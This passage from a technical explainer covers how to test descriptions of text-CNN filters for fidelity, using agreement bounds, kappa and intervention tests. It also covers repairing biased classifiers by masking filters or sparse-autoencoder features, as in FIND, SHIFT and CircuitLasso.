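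| Slots shuffled within filters | Retrained | How much information the layer loses without order |
| Slots shuffled across filters | Unchanged and retrained | How much depends on which slots belong together, and how much of that retraining repairs |
| The 100 weights shuffled inside each slot | Retrained | What the learned directions contribute at equal slot lengths |
| No first layer | Retrained | Whether the network needs the layer at all |

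Shuffling the weights inside each slot is a better control than a new random layer because it keeps each slot's length and individual values, and destroys only the match between the weights and the embedding dimensions. It also shows that the word "values" in the original claim is ambiguous, since a shuffled layer has exactly the same values as the trained one but would probably do about as badly as a random layer.

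Each version needs several runs, each with a new shuffle and a different seed, the number that fixes the run's random choices. Wieting and Kiela used five seeds for each encoder and found standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.5 points on MR and SST-2. The variation is probably larger with only 32 filters, because one unlucky draw matters more. At the published 82 seconds per epoch, a five-epoch run takes about seven minutes, so ten runs each of the original network and the five retrained versions would take about seven hours (own calculation). Because every version labels the same test reviews, one can also count the reviews on which two networks disagree, which is more sensitive than comparing their accuracies.

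The test set should also include short texts whose sentiment depends on word order. "Great not dull" and "dull not great" contain the same three words, so a classifier that ignores order must give them the same label and get one wrong. The toy classifier with the additional filter D, which responds only to "not dull", labels both correctly, with sums of 2 and −3. If we swap only D's slots, D responds to "dull not" instead, the sums become −2 and 1, and both labels are wrong. The same swap would hardly change the accuracy on a test set of ordinary reviews, where such pairs are rare.

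## Checking that the description matches the model

Shuffling and freezing show how much a layer contributes, but not whether a description of its filters is correct. To test the description, one can turn it into a program that looks for the listed phrases, combines the evidence by the stated rule and labels each review positive or negative. One then runs the program and the network on reviews that weren't used to write the description. The description's fidelity is the share of these reviews on which the two labels match. Fidelity doesn't depend on the true labels, so where the network mistakes a complaint for praise, a faithful description must make the same mistake.

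Accuracy is the share of outputs that match the true labels. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes rules extracted to mimic a model, which need high fidelity, from rules extracted to classify well, which need high accuracy on new data. Perfect fidelity implies equal accuracy. For example, *NN2Rules* (2022) converts an entire network into a list of rules that always agrees with it, so the two have the same test accuracy. Equal accuracy doesn't imply perfect fidelity, which matters for the text CNN that Libovický rebuilt in 2019 because he reports only accuracies.

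### From filters to rules

Libovický started from the word lists described earlier, which give the highest-scoring words for every slot, and turned each filter into yes-or-no features in two ways. In the "and" version, a filter's feature is present if the review contains an n-gram with a listed word in every slot. In the "or" version, each slot becomes a separate feature, present if any of its listed words occurs anywhere in the review. Both versions replace max-pooling with a check for a match. Each feature present then adds one point to the class that the filter's output weight favours, and the class with more points wins.

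The toy classifier shows what gets lost on the way. Suppose we list all words with a positive slot score, let an empty slot match any word, and count a tie as negative:

| Text | Network | "And" rules | "Or" rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| the very great film | 1.25, positive | 1, positive | 1, positive |
| great film | 1, positive | 0, negative | 1, positive |
| the film not great | −3, negative | −1, negative | 0, negative |
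| the dull film | −2, negative | −1, negative | −1, negative |
| not the very great film | 0.25, positive | 1, positive | 0, negative |

Both sets of rules agree with the network on four of the five texts. The "and" rules disagree with it on "great film" because they require a listed word in both of filter A's slots, whereas in the network "great" alone is enough. The "or" rules disagree with it on the last text because they count "not" and "great" as two points for filter B, while the network keeps only B's best n-gram, "not the". On that text the "or" rules are right about the film and the network is wrong, so the rules have 100% accuracy but 80% fidelity.

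Libovický used 25,000 IMDb reviews for testing. Each row of his results belongs to a separately trained network with filters of every width up to the one shown, 500 of each:

| Widths | Network | "And" rules | "Or" rules | Retrained linear classifier | Network minus "and" rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.4% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 86.2% | 0.4 |
| 1–2 | 85.9% | 82.4% | 81.5% | 86.2% | 3.5 |
| 1–3 | 87.2% | 81.8% | 81.4% | 86.0% | 5.4 |
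| 1–4 | 87.7% | 81.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% | 5.8 |
| 1–5 | 87.8% | 82.0% | 81.6% | 85.9% | 5.8 |

The network gains 4.4 points from the wider filters, while the "and" rules lose one point. Word rules therefore describe narrow filters far better than wide ones. A filter of width 1 has a single slot, so its list leaves out only the sizes of the scores and the words below the cut-off. The rules for a wide filter also don't capture how a high score in one slot can make up for a low one in another, and they omit words with strongly negative scores, such as "not" in filter A. Some of the growing gap may come from the number of filters, because each row adds 500 and the rules weight them all equally, even if some have little effect on the network's output. Scoring the rules for each width separately would show how much of the gap comes from width.

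The "and" and "or" rules differ by less than a point. Libovický concludes from this that the filters of width 1 are the most important and that neither reading of the wider filters is entirely correct. I agree with the second conclusion. The first may be true of the rules, but the network's own accuracy rises when it has wider filters, so it evidently uses them.

### The retrained classifier

The linear classifier in the table uses the same yes-or-no features but learns a new weight for each from the training reviews. Based on its results, Libovický writes that the rules "fully reconstruct" a sentiment model. At width 1, however, the classifier is 2.8 points more accurate than the network, so the two must disagree on at least 700 of the 25,000 reviews (own calculation). Because the classifier is a new model, its accuracy is not evidence that the rules describe the network.

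Its accuracy also stays between 85.9% and 86.2% while the network's rises by 4.4 points, so the word lists don't capture whatever the wide filters add to the network. The simple linear classifier of Shanto and colleagues was even more accurate on IMDb and used no network, so a classifier can be accurate without reproducing what the filters do.

The same thing happens in knowledge distillation, where a "student" network trains on the outputs of a "teacher". *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that students can make very different predictions from their teachers even when they have the capacity to match them perfectly. When student and teacher share an architecture, the mismatch can even accompany better results on new data. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a weak, statistically insignificant correlation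 between how closely a student agrees with its teacher and how well the student performs.

### How far accuracy limits agreement

Two accuracies do set limits on fidelity. Let p be the network's accuracy, q the description's and a the share of reviews on which they agree. With two classes, two wrong answers are always the same answer, so the labels differ only where one is right and the other wrong. Disagreement is smallest when the more accurate model's errors are all among the other's errors. It is largest when the errors overlap as little as possible. This gives

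$$|p+q-1| \;\le\; a \;\le\; 1-|p-q|$$

For the network with all five widths and its "and" rules, the error rates are 12.2% and 18.0%. If no errors coincide, the two disagree on 30.2% of reviews and agree on 69.8%. If the rules repeat every error of the network, they disagree on 5.8% and agree on 94.2%. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, also give the agreement to expect if the errors are independent:

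$$a_{\text{chance}} = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

| Comparison | Lowest agreement | Independent errors | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 1, network and "and" rules | 66.4% | 72.0% | 99.6% |
| Widths 1–5, network and "and" rules | 69.8% | 74.2% | 94.2% |
| Width 1, network and retrained classifier | 69.6% | 74.2% | 97.2% |
| Widths 1–5, network and retrained classifier | 73.7% | 77.1% | 98.1% |

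I calculated all these figures from the published accuracies. The rules for the wide network must disagree with it on at least 5.8% of reviews. At width 1, the accuracies are only 0.4 points apart, but the rules and the network could still disagree on a third of all reviews. That much disagreement is unlikely for rules taken from the network's own filters, but only comparing their labels could rule it out.

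Because a description of a fairly accurate network can reach 74% agreement without repeating its errors more often than chance, raw agreement looks better than it is. Geirhos and colleagues correct for this with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{a - a_{\text{chance}}}{1 - a_{\text{chance}}}$$

If the wide network and its rules agreed on 85% of reviews, κ would be 0.42, and the rules would repeat 62% of the network's errors, compared with 18% if the errors were independent (my calculations). I find the share of repeated errors easier to interpret than κ, and it concerns the reviews where a user most needs the description.

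Unequal accuracies also limit κ, which can't exceed 0.78 here (own calculation). Because of this kind of limit, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) advises against reading κ without the two accuracies beside it. The paper also adds confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the tested cases with replacement and recalculating κ. In its simulations, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 cases. Many published differences between image models were statistically insignificant. A test of a filter description should therefore use thousands of reviews, which takes little work because the network supplies the labels and nobody has to annotate the text.

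Extra information can make the limits much tighter. Zhao, Singh and colleagues' single linear rule for Yelp reviews had the same accuracy as their network, 90.67%. Equal accuracy at that level is compatible with any agreement from 81.3% to 100%. But the rule is identical to the network in region 1, where the network makes 92% of its errors. Each therefore makes only about 75 errors elsewhere, so they disagree on at most 150 of the 10,000 reviews and agree on at least 98.5% (own calculation). However, the rule takes pooled values as inputs, so its high fidelity applies only to the output part of the network and doesn't show whether the filters are named correctly.

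### Predicting the effect of an edit

A description can match the network on every label and still be wrong about how the network reaches them. Geirhos and colleagues compare Quicksort and Mergesort, which use different procedures but always return the same sorted list. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* calls agreement of outputs external fidelity and agreement of the decision process internal fidelity. For a text CNN, one can test internal fidelity quite directly by computing the filters' pooled values and checking the description's claims against them.

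The first description of the toy classifier said that filter A supports the positive label unless "not" comes directly before "great". Inserting "not" into "the great film" gives "the not great film". According to the description, A should then output 0, and the deciding sum should be 0 − 3 = −3. But A still responds to "great film", as its summary card showed, so it outputs 1 and the sum is 1 − 3 = −2. The label is negative either way, so comparing only labels would miss the description's error about filter A. Each edit therefore also needs predictions for the pooled values and the deciding sum.

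*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) tests explanations that language models write for their own answers by inserting random adjectives before nouns. If the model's answer changes, the new explanation must mention the inserted word, or it counts as unfaithful. If the answer stays the same, the test gives no information. A global description of a text CNN can be tested more strictly because it predicts a label for every edited review, so an unchanged label also refutes the description if it predicted a change. The edits should therefore include some that seem important but shouldn't matter according to the description, such as adding a word of praise that isn't listed for any filter.

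Edits can also expose a description that fits ordinary reviews by coincidence. Suppose a filter responds to "delicious", but someone describes it as responding to "waiter". If satisfied customers often mention both, the description will predict the filter's values fairly well on restaurant reviews. Deleting "waiter" would leave the filter's value unchanged, which would refute the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws this distinction for language models, between reconstruction tests and intervention tests. A reconstruction test checks whether one can recover a model's internal state from its description, and passing it shows only that the description is sufficient to recover the state. An intervention test changes the state and checks whether the model responds as the description predicts.

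### What the strongest examples leave out

A common way to check a description of one unit is to look at the inputs that activate it most and ask whether the description fits them. Toy filter A shows the flaw. In the six reviews from its summary card, A reaches its threshold of 1 four times, and all four reviews contain "film":

| Description of filter A | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
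| responds to "very great" | 1 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 4 |
| responds to "great" | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| responds to "film" | 4 of 4 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Recall is the share of the filter's high-scoring reviews that fit the description. Precision is the share of reviews fitting the description in which the filter scores high. Overlap is the number of reviews that meet both conditions divided by the number that meet at least one. "Film" has perfect recall, although the word scores 0 in both of A's slots. "Very great" has perfect precision but misses most of A's high-scoring reviews. "Great" ranks first only on overlap, and it still leaves out the effect of "not".

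Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that asking people to judge the highest-activating inputs measures only recall. They also propose two checks for any score of how well a description matches a unit. Randomly removing half of the labels that mark where the described concept occurs should lower the score, and so should adding labels where the concept is absent. Only five of 18 scores passed both checks, including overlap and the correlation between the concept's presence and the unit's activation, but the frequently used AUC did not.

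Computing a correlation requires judgements on weakly activating inputs too, which makes human ratings expensive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate the full cost at about $600 for one description of one unit in an image network. They cut the total cost of their study from $108,000 to $720 by choosing the most informative images and combining unreliable ratings statistically. A phrase list for a text CNN avoids most of this expense, because a text search finds every review that contains a phrase. People only need to judge which reviews fit broader names such as "praise for reliability".

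If the description includes slot scores, a program can also use it to predict the pooled value. *NeuronScope* scores its descriptions of language-model neurons by correlating predicted and true activations on held-out text. But correlation ignores scale. A description that always predicts half the true value gets a perfect score, even though it would understate the filter's contribution to the sum that decides the label and could lead the program to predict the wrong label. The average size of the error should therefore be reported with the correlation.

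The test reviews should also include some that activate the filter moderately, since *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) found that image networks use several ranges of a unit's activation in their decisions. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) adds that explanations based only on the highest activations are easy to manipulate.

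Bolukbasi and colleagues studied BERT by sorting each of four text collections by a neuron's activation, dividing it into five equal groups, and checking whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Within a single collection, 23 to 30% of word-neuron pairs showed this pattern, but only 1.9% showed it in all four. To check the description of a text CNN filter, one can sort reviews into five groups in the same way and count the described phrase in each. If the phrase is common in the top group and equally rare in the other four, the description covers only the filter's strongest responses.

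Bolukbasi and colleagues also ran a control that few descriptions of filters include. They collected the sentences that scored highest on random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. Both annotators found a pattern for 27 of 33 random directions and for 20 of 25 neurons, so a convincing theme is weak evidence that training gave a unit that meaning. The same could happen with a text CNN, since words with similar embeddings get similar scores from any filter, including one with random weights. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls an interpretation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects how the model reasons. It warns that a plausible but unfaithful interpretation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it.

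### Text from outside the training domain

A description that matches a network on familiar text can fail on other text. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets correctly. They then simplified the vectors that determine which earlier brackets the network attends to. With only four dimensions left, the simplified version's predictions matched the original's nearly 100% of the time on bracket patterns from the training set. On new patterns, the original network remained almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. Another simplification did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting, which also means it didn't match the original faithfully. For networks trained on Java code, there were similar gaps between the simplified and original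 versions on other programming languages.

The complete table of slot scores describes the first layer of a text CNN exactly, so inaccuracy comes only from shortening it. A table cut to the 20 words per slot that matter most in film reviews may omit "leaks" and "refund", which could decide the label of a kettle review. One can measure this effect by shortening the table step by step and recording the fidelity at each length, separately for film, electronics and restaurant reviews. The results would show how many words the description needs and where it stops being reliable.

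As with purity, high fidelity means little when one class dominates the predictions. If the network labels 90% of the posts in a repair forum negative, a program that always answers "negative" has a fidelity of 90%. The description has to beat this baseline, and should also do so on the posts the network labels positive.

### Results that would refute a description

Testers should write down a description's predictions and the required level of agreement before looking at the results. Otherwise they can easily explain away each failure by adding another exception. The table lists common claims and the findings that would count against them.

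| Claim | Test | Result that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| The description reproduces the network's labels | Compare labels on thousands of new reviews, and separately on the network's errors | Agreement below the required level, or errors repeated no more often than chance |
| The filter responds to this phrase | Collect all reviews that contain the phrase | The filter's value is often low, with no exception listed |
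| The phrase list is complete | Examine reviews from five bands of the filter's values | Unlisted phrases produce many of the high or middling values |
| The filter's name fits | Write new phrases that fit the name; name some filters with random weights too | The filter ignores most of the new phrases (if the random filters get equally convincing names, the name has no support) |
| "Not" switches the filter off | Insert "not" before the phrase in real reviews | The filter's value stays high, even if the label changes |
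| The filter always supports the positive class | Raise its value slightly and hold the others fixed, in many reviews and at all positions | The deciding sum falls in some of them |
| The order of the words doesn't matter | Swap words in short phrases such as "great not dull" | The network's label changes and the predicted one doesn't |
| The description holds beyond film reviews | Repeat the comparison of labels on other products and websites | Agreement drops sharply or doesn't beat a constant answer |

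## Using filter descriptions to repair a classifier

A description of the filters can also guide repairs. If a filter responds to something unrelated to the reviewer's opinion, one can disconnect it from the output layer and keep the rest of the network. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) tested whether ordinary people can decide which filters to disconnect. The participants' choices reduced gender bias in one classifier and improved another's performance on text from a new source, but in a third task they made the bias worse.

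### From word cloud to mask

FIND stands for "feature investigation and disabling". For a text CNN, the procedure is:

1. For each filter, collect the n-grams that max-pooling selects in the training texts. Print them as a word cloud, with higher-scoring n-grams in larger type.
2. Ask people which class the word cloud suggests.
3. Compare the majority's answer with the filter's class identity.
4. Switch off the filter if the two differ, or if people say that the word cloud fits either class equally well.
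5. Freeze the filters and retrain only the output layer on the original training texts.

Unlike the summary card described earlier, the word cloud has no slot scores, clusters or negative n-grams. Without a threshold, it also includes accidental n-grams, though in small type. But people can judge it without knowing what a filter is. The procedure suits network (a) but not network (b), because the third step needs a class identity for every filter.

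A mask switches the filters off. Let W be the table of output weights, with one row per class and one column per filter, and let M be a table of the same size filled with ones. To switch off a filter, one sets its column in M to zero. The class totals are then

$$\mathbf{o} = (W \odot M)\,\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{b}$$

where **p** holds the pooled values, **b** holds one constant per class, and ⊙ multiplies entries in the same position.

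As an invented example, take a classifier trained on clothing reviews with three filters. G responds to praise, H to complaints, and Y to phrases like "my 3 year old". With the positive class in the top row, masking Y gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.1 & 0.6 \\ 0.2 & 0.9 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} \odot \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.1 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.9 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

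Subtracting the bottom row from the top one gives output weights of 0.6 for G, −0.8 for H and 0.5 for Y, which drops to 0 after masking. Two reviews show the effect:

| Review | Pooled values of G, H, Y | Original sum | Y switched off | Y off, constant raised by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile review of a children's album | 0, 1, 2 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Mildly favourable review of a coat | 0.5, 0.6, 1 | 0.32 | −0.18 | 0.22 |

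The original network mislabels the album review because the parent mentions a child's age. Masking Y corrects this but causes the network to mislabel the coat review, because the network was trained with Y's usual contribution. If Y's average pooled value in clothing reviews is 0.8, that contribution is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and retraining can restore it by adjusting the constants. The filters have to stay frozen during retraining because the training reviews still contain "my 3 year old", and a filter could learn to detect it again.

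### Whether people recognise useful filters

All the experiments used the same small network design, with ten filters for each of the widths 2, 3 and 4, fixed embeddings of 300 numbers, and texts cut or padded to 150 words. For each task, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained three networks from different random seeds and averaged the results. Ten workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, answered each question.

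The first study tested the word clouds themselves. The networks learned from only 500 Yelp reviews, so that some filters would be useful and others would fit accidents of the small sample. Workers said whether a cloud conveyed positive sentiment, negative sentiment or neither, and whether it did so mostly or partially. A filter scored 2 points for an answer that fully agreed with its class identity and −2 for one that fully contradicted it. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues ranked the 30 filters by average score, divided them into three groups of ten, and tested the networks with different groups switched off:

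| Filters switched off | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 0.732 |
| Ten rated best | 66.0% | 0.676 |
| Middle ten | 69.5% | 0.710 |
| Ten rated worst | 74.2% | 0.743 |
| Best and middle | 57.0% | 0.599 |
| Best and worst | 66.8% | 0.678 |
| Middle and worst | 69.4% | 0.705 |

F1 combines precision and recall for one class into a single number, and macro F1 summarises it over all classes. Switching off the best-rated filters lowered macro F1 more than switching off either of the other two groups, while switching off the worst-rated filters raised it slightly. That increase was smaller than the standard deviation between networks, which was about 0.04 over the three runs.

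One of the worst-rated filters had output weights of 0.209 for positive and 0.385 for negative, but some workers thought its word cloud was positive. The procedure looks for mismatches like this. The study doesn't show whether people choose filters better than a simple calculation would. It could have tested this by comparing their choices with the ten least influential filters, measured by output weight and the spread of pooled values, which can be identified without any workers.

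The worst-rated filters were sometimes useful. In a second task, a classifier trained on 100 examples sorted product reviews into four categories, and switching off its worst-rated filters lowered macro F1 from 0.829 to 0.821.

The results also depend on how well the word clouds describe the units. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues repeated the study with a recurrent network, making the word clouds from the three words in each text that contributed most to a unit's value, whether they raised or lowered it. On Yelp, switching off the best-rated units lowered macro F1 by only 0.001, while switching off the middle group lowered it by 0.014. They suspect that these word clouds didn't describe the units accurately.

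### Removing gender bias

The second study used networks trained on data with a known gender bias. One task was to tell from a short biography whether someone was a surgeon or a nurse. Most surgeons in the data were men and most nurses were women, so classifiers often get female surgeons and male nurses wrong. The other task was to detect abusive posts, using a collection that tends to make classifiers label non-abusive posts about women as abusive.

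To measure the bias, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues compared the network's overall error rate with its rate on texts containing male or female terms, such as "he" or "mother". For false positives the measure is

$$\text{FPED} = |\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_{\text{male}}| + |\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_{\text{female}}|$$

and the measure for false negatives has the same form. If the overall rate lies between the other two, the sum is simply the gap between them. In the biography task, a false positive is a surgeon labelled as a nurse, so a value of 0.250 would mean that this happened 25 percentage points more often to one gender than to the other.

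| Task | Who chose the filters | Filters switched off (of 30) | False-positive gap | False-negative gap | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Nobody (original) | 0 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| Biographies | Crowd | 11.33 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| Biographies | One annotator, stricter rule | 12 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Abusive posts | Nobody (original) | 0 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
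| Abusive posts | Crowd | 12 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
| Abusive posts | One annotator, stricter rule | 18 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

For the biographies, the crowd's choices cut the false-negative gap by more than half and lowered macro F1 by less than two points. Workers had been instructed not to treat gender terms as evidence for either job, but many filters responded to phrases that combined gender and job terms, like "his surgical expertise" and "she supervises nursing students". Most workers assigned these filters to the matching job, which kept them switched on. An annotator then switched off every filter whose prominent n-grams contained a gender term, even if they also contained job terms. This removed only slightly more filters on average but reduced both gaps further.

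For the abusive posts, the crowd's choices increased both gaps. Filters that mixed the two signals again remained, such as one that responded to "these girls are terrible". The gaps may have grown because switching off 12 other filters left the network more dependent on the mixed ones, and retraining on the same biased posts then gave them more weight. Comparing the output weights before and after retraining would test this.

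The stricter rule removed 18 filters and reduced both gaps below their original values, but macro F1 fell by four points. Most of the drop was in detecting abuse, where F1 fell from 0.682 to 0.614. On a second collection of posts, not used in training, the stricter rule reduced the false-negative gap and left the false-positive gap about the same. This result is weak evidence either way, because the original networks had an F1 of only 0.179 for abusive posts in that collection.

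Under the stricter rule, the annotator was looking for one known bias, so a program with a list of gender terms could have done much the same. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues say that FIND can also remove problems nobody knew about beforehand. The crowd's results on biographies give that claim some support, but the best results on both tasks came from someone who knew what to remove.

### Text from another source

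In the third study, the networks learned to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from old internet discussion groups. They then had to classify texts from another source. Many of the word clouds for atheism contained names such as "Keith", "Gregg" and "Schneider". The names of regular contributors help to classify posts from their own discussion group but are useless for texts from elsewhere.

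The crowd switched off an average of 14.33 of the 30 filters. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues report that macro F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on the newsgroups but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on Religion, a separate set of web pages about the same two subjects. On those pages, the F1 for atheism rose by about 15 points from 0.567. Whether this counts as a repair depends on where the classifier will be used, since the original network was better at sorting messages from the same newsgroups.

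The gains for sentiment were much smaller. After training networks on Amazon clothing reviews, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues switched off six filters on the crowd's advice. One of them responded strongly to "my … year old", as in "my 3 year old son loves this", and supported the positive class. The phrase often appears in favourable reviews of clothes but expresses no opinion. Macro F1 changed as follows:

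| Test reviews | Original | Six filters switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.862 | 0.856 |
| Digital music | 0.695 | 0.701 |
| Mixed products | 0.793 | 0.797 |

Music reviews remained far harder to classify than clothing reviews, so the six filters can explain only a small part of the difference. Most filters already responded to ordinary opinion words. The remaining difficulty probably comes from what the filters fail to detect, such as complaints specific to music, and switching filters off can't make the classifier detect these.

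### Compared with correcting single predictions

Earlier methods for correcting a classifier use local explanations. A person sees which words led to one prediction and marks the irrelevant ones, and the program either creates new training examples without those words or deletes them from the training data. For the album review in the invented example, the person would mark "year old". But someone would first have to come across a review in which the phrase affected the prediction, and the network would need enough such corrections to learn to ignore it.

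Masking filter Y changes how the classifier treats every review, including those nobody has looked at. It also avoids a problem that Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues cite from earlier work, where corrections that each improved one prediction together made the classifier worse. However, they did not directly compare masking with correcting single predictions. Correcting single predictions is more precise, because a person can reject "she" and accept "nursing" in the same phrase, while a mask can only remove the whole filter.

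Switching off a filter that responds to several kinds of phrases also discards its responses to useful phrases, which is a serious limitation. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest training networks to represent different kinds of information separately. Another option, which they did not try, is to edit a text CNN's pooling step so that a filter ignores n-grams containing a gender term and passes on its highest score among the rest. A filter that responds to "she supervises nursing students" could then still respond to nursing, though perhaps more weakly.

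Workers can also be wrong about a filter that works. If a Yelp filter's word cloud showed only "go wrong", workers would call it negative and the procedure would switch it off, even though the phrase usually signals praise on Yelp. Duplicate filters cause a similar problem. If two copies of a praise filter have output weights of +3 and −2, the procedure would remove only the copy with −2. This would raise the total weight on praise from 1 to 3 until retraining corrected it. Comparing accuracy on held-out reviews before and after each change would expose the worst of these mistakes.

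The human effort grows with the number of filters. Ten workers reviewing thirty filters give 300 answers per network, or 900 for the three networks in each task, and Kim's network with 300 filters would need 3,000 (own calculation). Reviewing the most influential filters first would reduce this effort. The visual tool that Kerrigan and colleagues built for language models counts the correct and incorrect labels among the texts that activate each feature, so reviewers could instead start with features that often accompany errors. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* trains the sparse autoencoder so that a small group of features is enough to reproduce the classifier's decisions, which leaves fewer to review.

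### Switching off features in language models

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to larger networks in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They introduced a method called SHIFT and tested it on biographies from the same source, this time of professors and nurses. They made the training data as misleading as possible by including only male professors and female nurses. Gender therefore predicted the job perfectly, and the labels did not determine which of the two the classifier was supposed to learn.

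The classifier used the internal values of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Marks and colleagues divided these values into features with sparse autoencoders and estimated how much each feature affected the classifier's performance. This left 67 features, which they inspected by hand. They judged 55 irrelevant to the job, including some that promote words associated with women, and set them to zero. The test set contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

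| Version of the classifier | Accuracy on job | Accuracy on gender (50% is best) | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off by hand | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
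| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The worst group is the combination of job and gender with the lowest accuracy. Judging features by hand worked as well overall as choosing them with gender labels, and better for the worst group. It also made the classifier perform nearly as well as one trained on balanced data. These results aren't directly comparable with FIND's, because the jobs, training data and measures differ, and the judges here were the researchers rather than paid strangers.

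The neurons are more like a text CNN's filters than the autoencoder features are. Marks and colleagues also tried to judge the neurons by hand, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. First-layer filters are easier to read because they work directly on words. But the filters that mixed gender and occupation still limited what FIND could achieve, and autoencoder features may succeed because they separate such signals more cleanly.

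Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the test with two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They also introduced CircuitLasso, which selects features by fitting a linear model that can use only a few of them. A person then picks out the ones related to gender. These are the accuracies for the worst group:

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
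|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.4% | 4.1% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 76.0% | 43.7% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT, retrained | 89.0% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso | 75.8% | 50.5% | 69.8% |
| CircuitLasso, retrained | 88.7% | 92.9% | 91.5% |
| Concept bottleneck | 67.7% | 86.8% | 91.5% |

Marks and colleagues concluded that switching off the features brought most of the improvement. That holds for Pythia-70M, but in Gemma-2-2B retraining added about as much as switching off the features did, raising the worst group by another 49 points after SHIFT and 42 after CircuitLasso. This supports retraining as FIND's last step, which the code page from Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also describes as necessary. The concept bottleneck, which predicts from how closely a text matches a list of named concepts, did as well as CircuitLasso on the largest model. The advantage of inspecting features by hand is therefore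 clearest for the smallest model.

CircuitLasso took 107 seconds on Gemma-2-9B, and SHIFT took 908. These times exclude the manual interpretation of features (59 for CircuitLasso and 71 for SHIFT), which may well have taken longer than either computation.

Researchers have therefore tried several ways to replace the human judge. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) switches off up to 200 features, chosen by their effect on gender accuracy in a balanced test set. This requires the gender labels that SHIFT was designed to do without. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) uses a language model to judge which features are interpretable. Scores with and without this check correlated at 0.81, so the check matters little for ranking autoencoders. The correlation doesn't show whether the model would agree with people about a particular feature.

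*NeuronTune* (2025) identifies misleading neurons automatically, sets them to zero and retrains the last layer. Its mathematical analysis shows that, under certain assumptions, the repaired classifier is closer to an unbiased one than the original was. But the weight on the misleading component stays the same, so the repaired classifier may still be biased.

### Checking the repair

Switching off a correctly described feature may also change very little. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in an image classifier, suppressing one selected feature throughout an image lowered the correct class's score by 0.098 on average, and suppressing it only where it was most active lowered the score by 0.007. The evidence was spread over many features and parts of the image. The same can happen in a text CNN when several filters pick the same phrase,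 as four did with "extremely pleased", so one should switch off duplicates together.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) proposes measuring how specific an edit is by switching off a feature and dividing the drop in the intended output by the average change in all the other outputs. A ratio near 1 means the edit changed the other outputs, on average, as much as the intended one.

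For the biography classifier, one could swap "he" with "she" and "his" with "her" in each test text and record how much the deciding sum changes. A successful repair should make this change much smaller, while replacing "surgical" with "nursing" should still move the sum almost as much as it did before the repair. This test needs no job labels, unlike the gaps in error rates, and it would also detect a remaining gender effect too small to change any predicted label in the test set.
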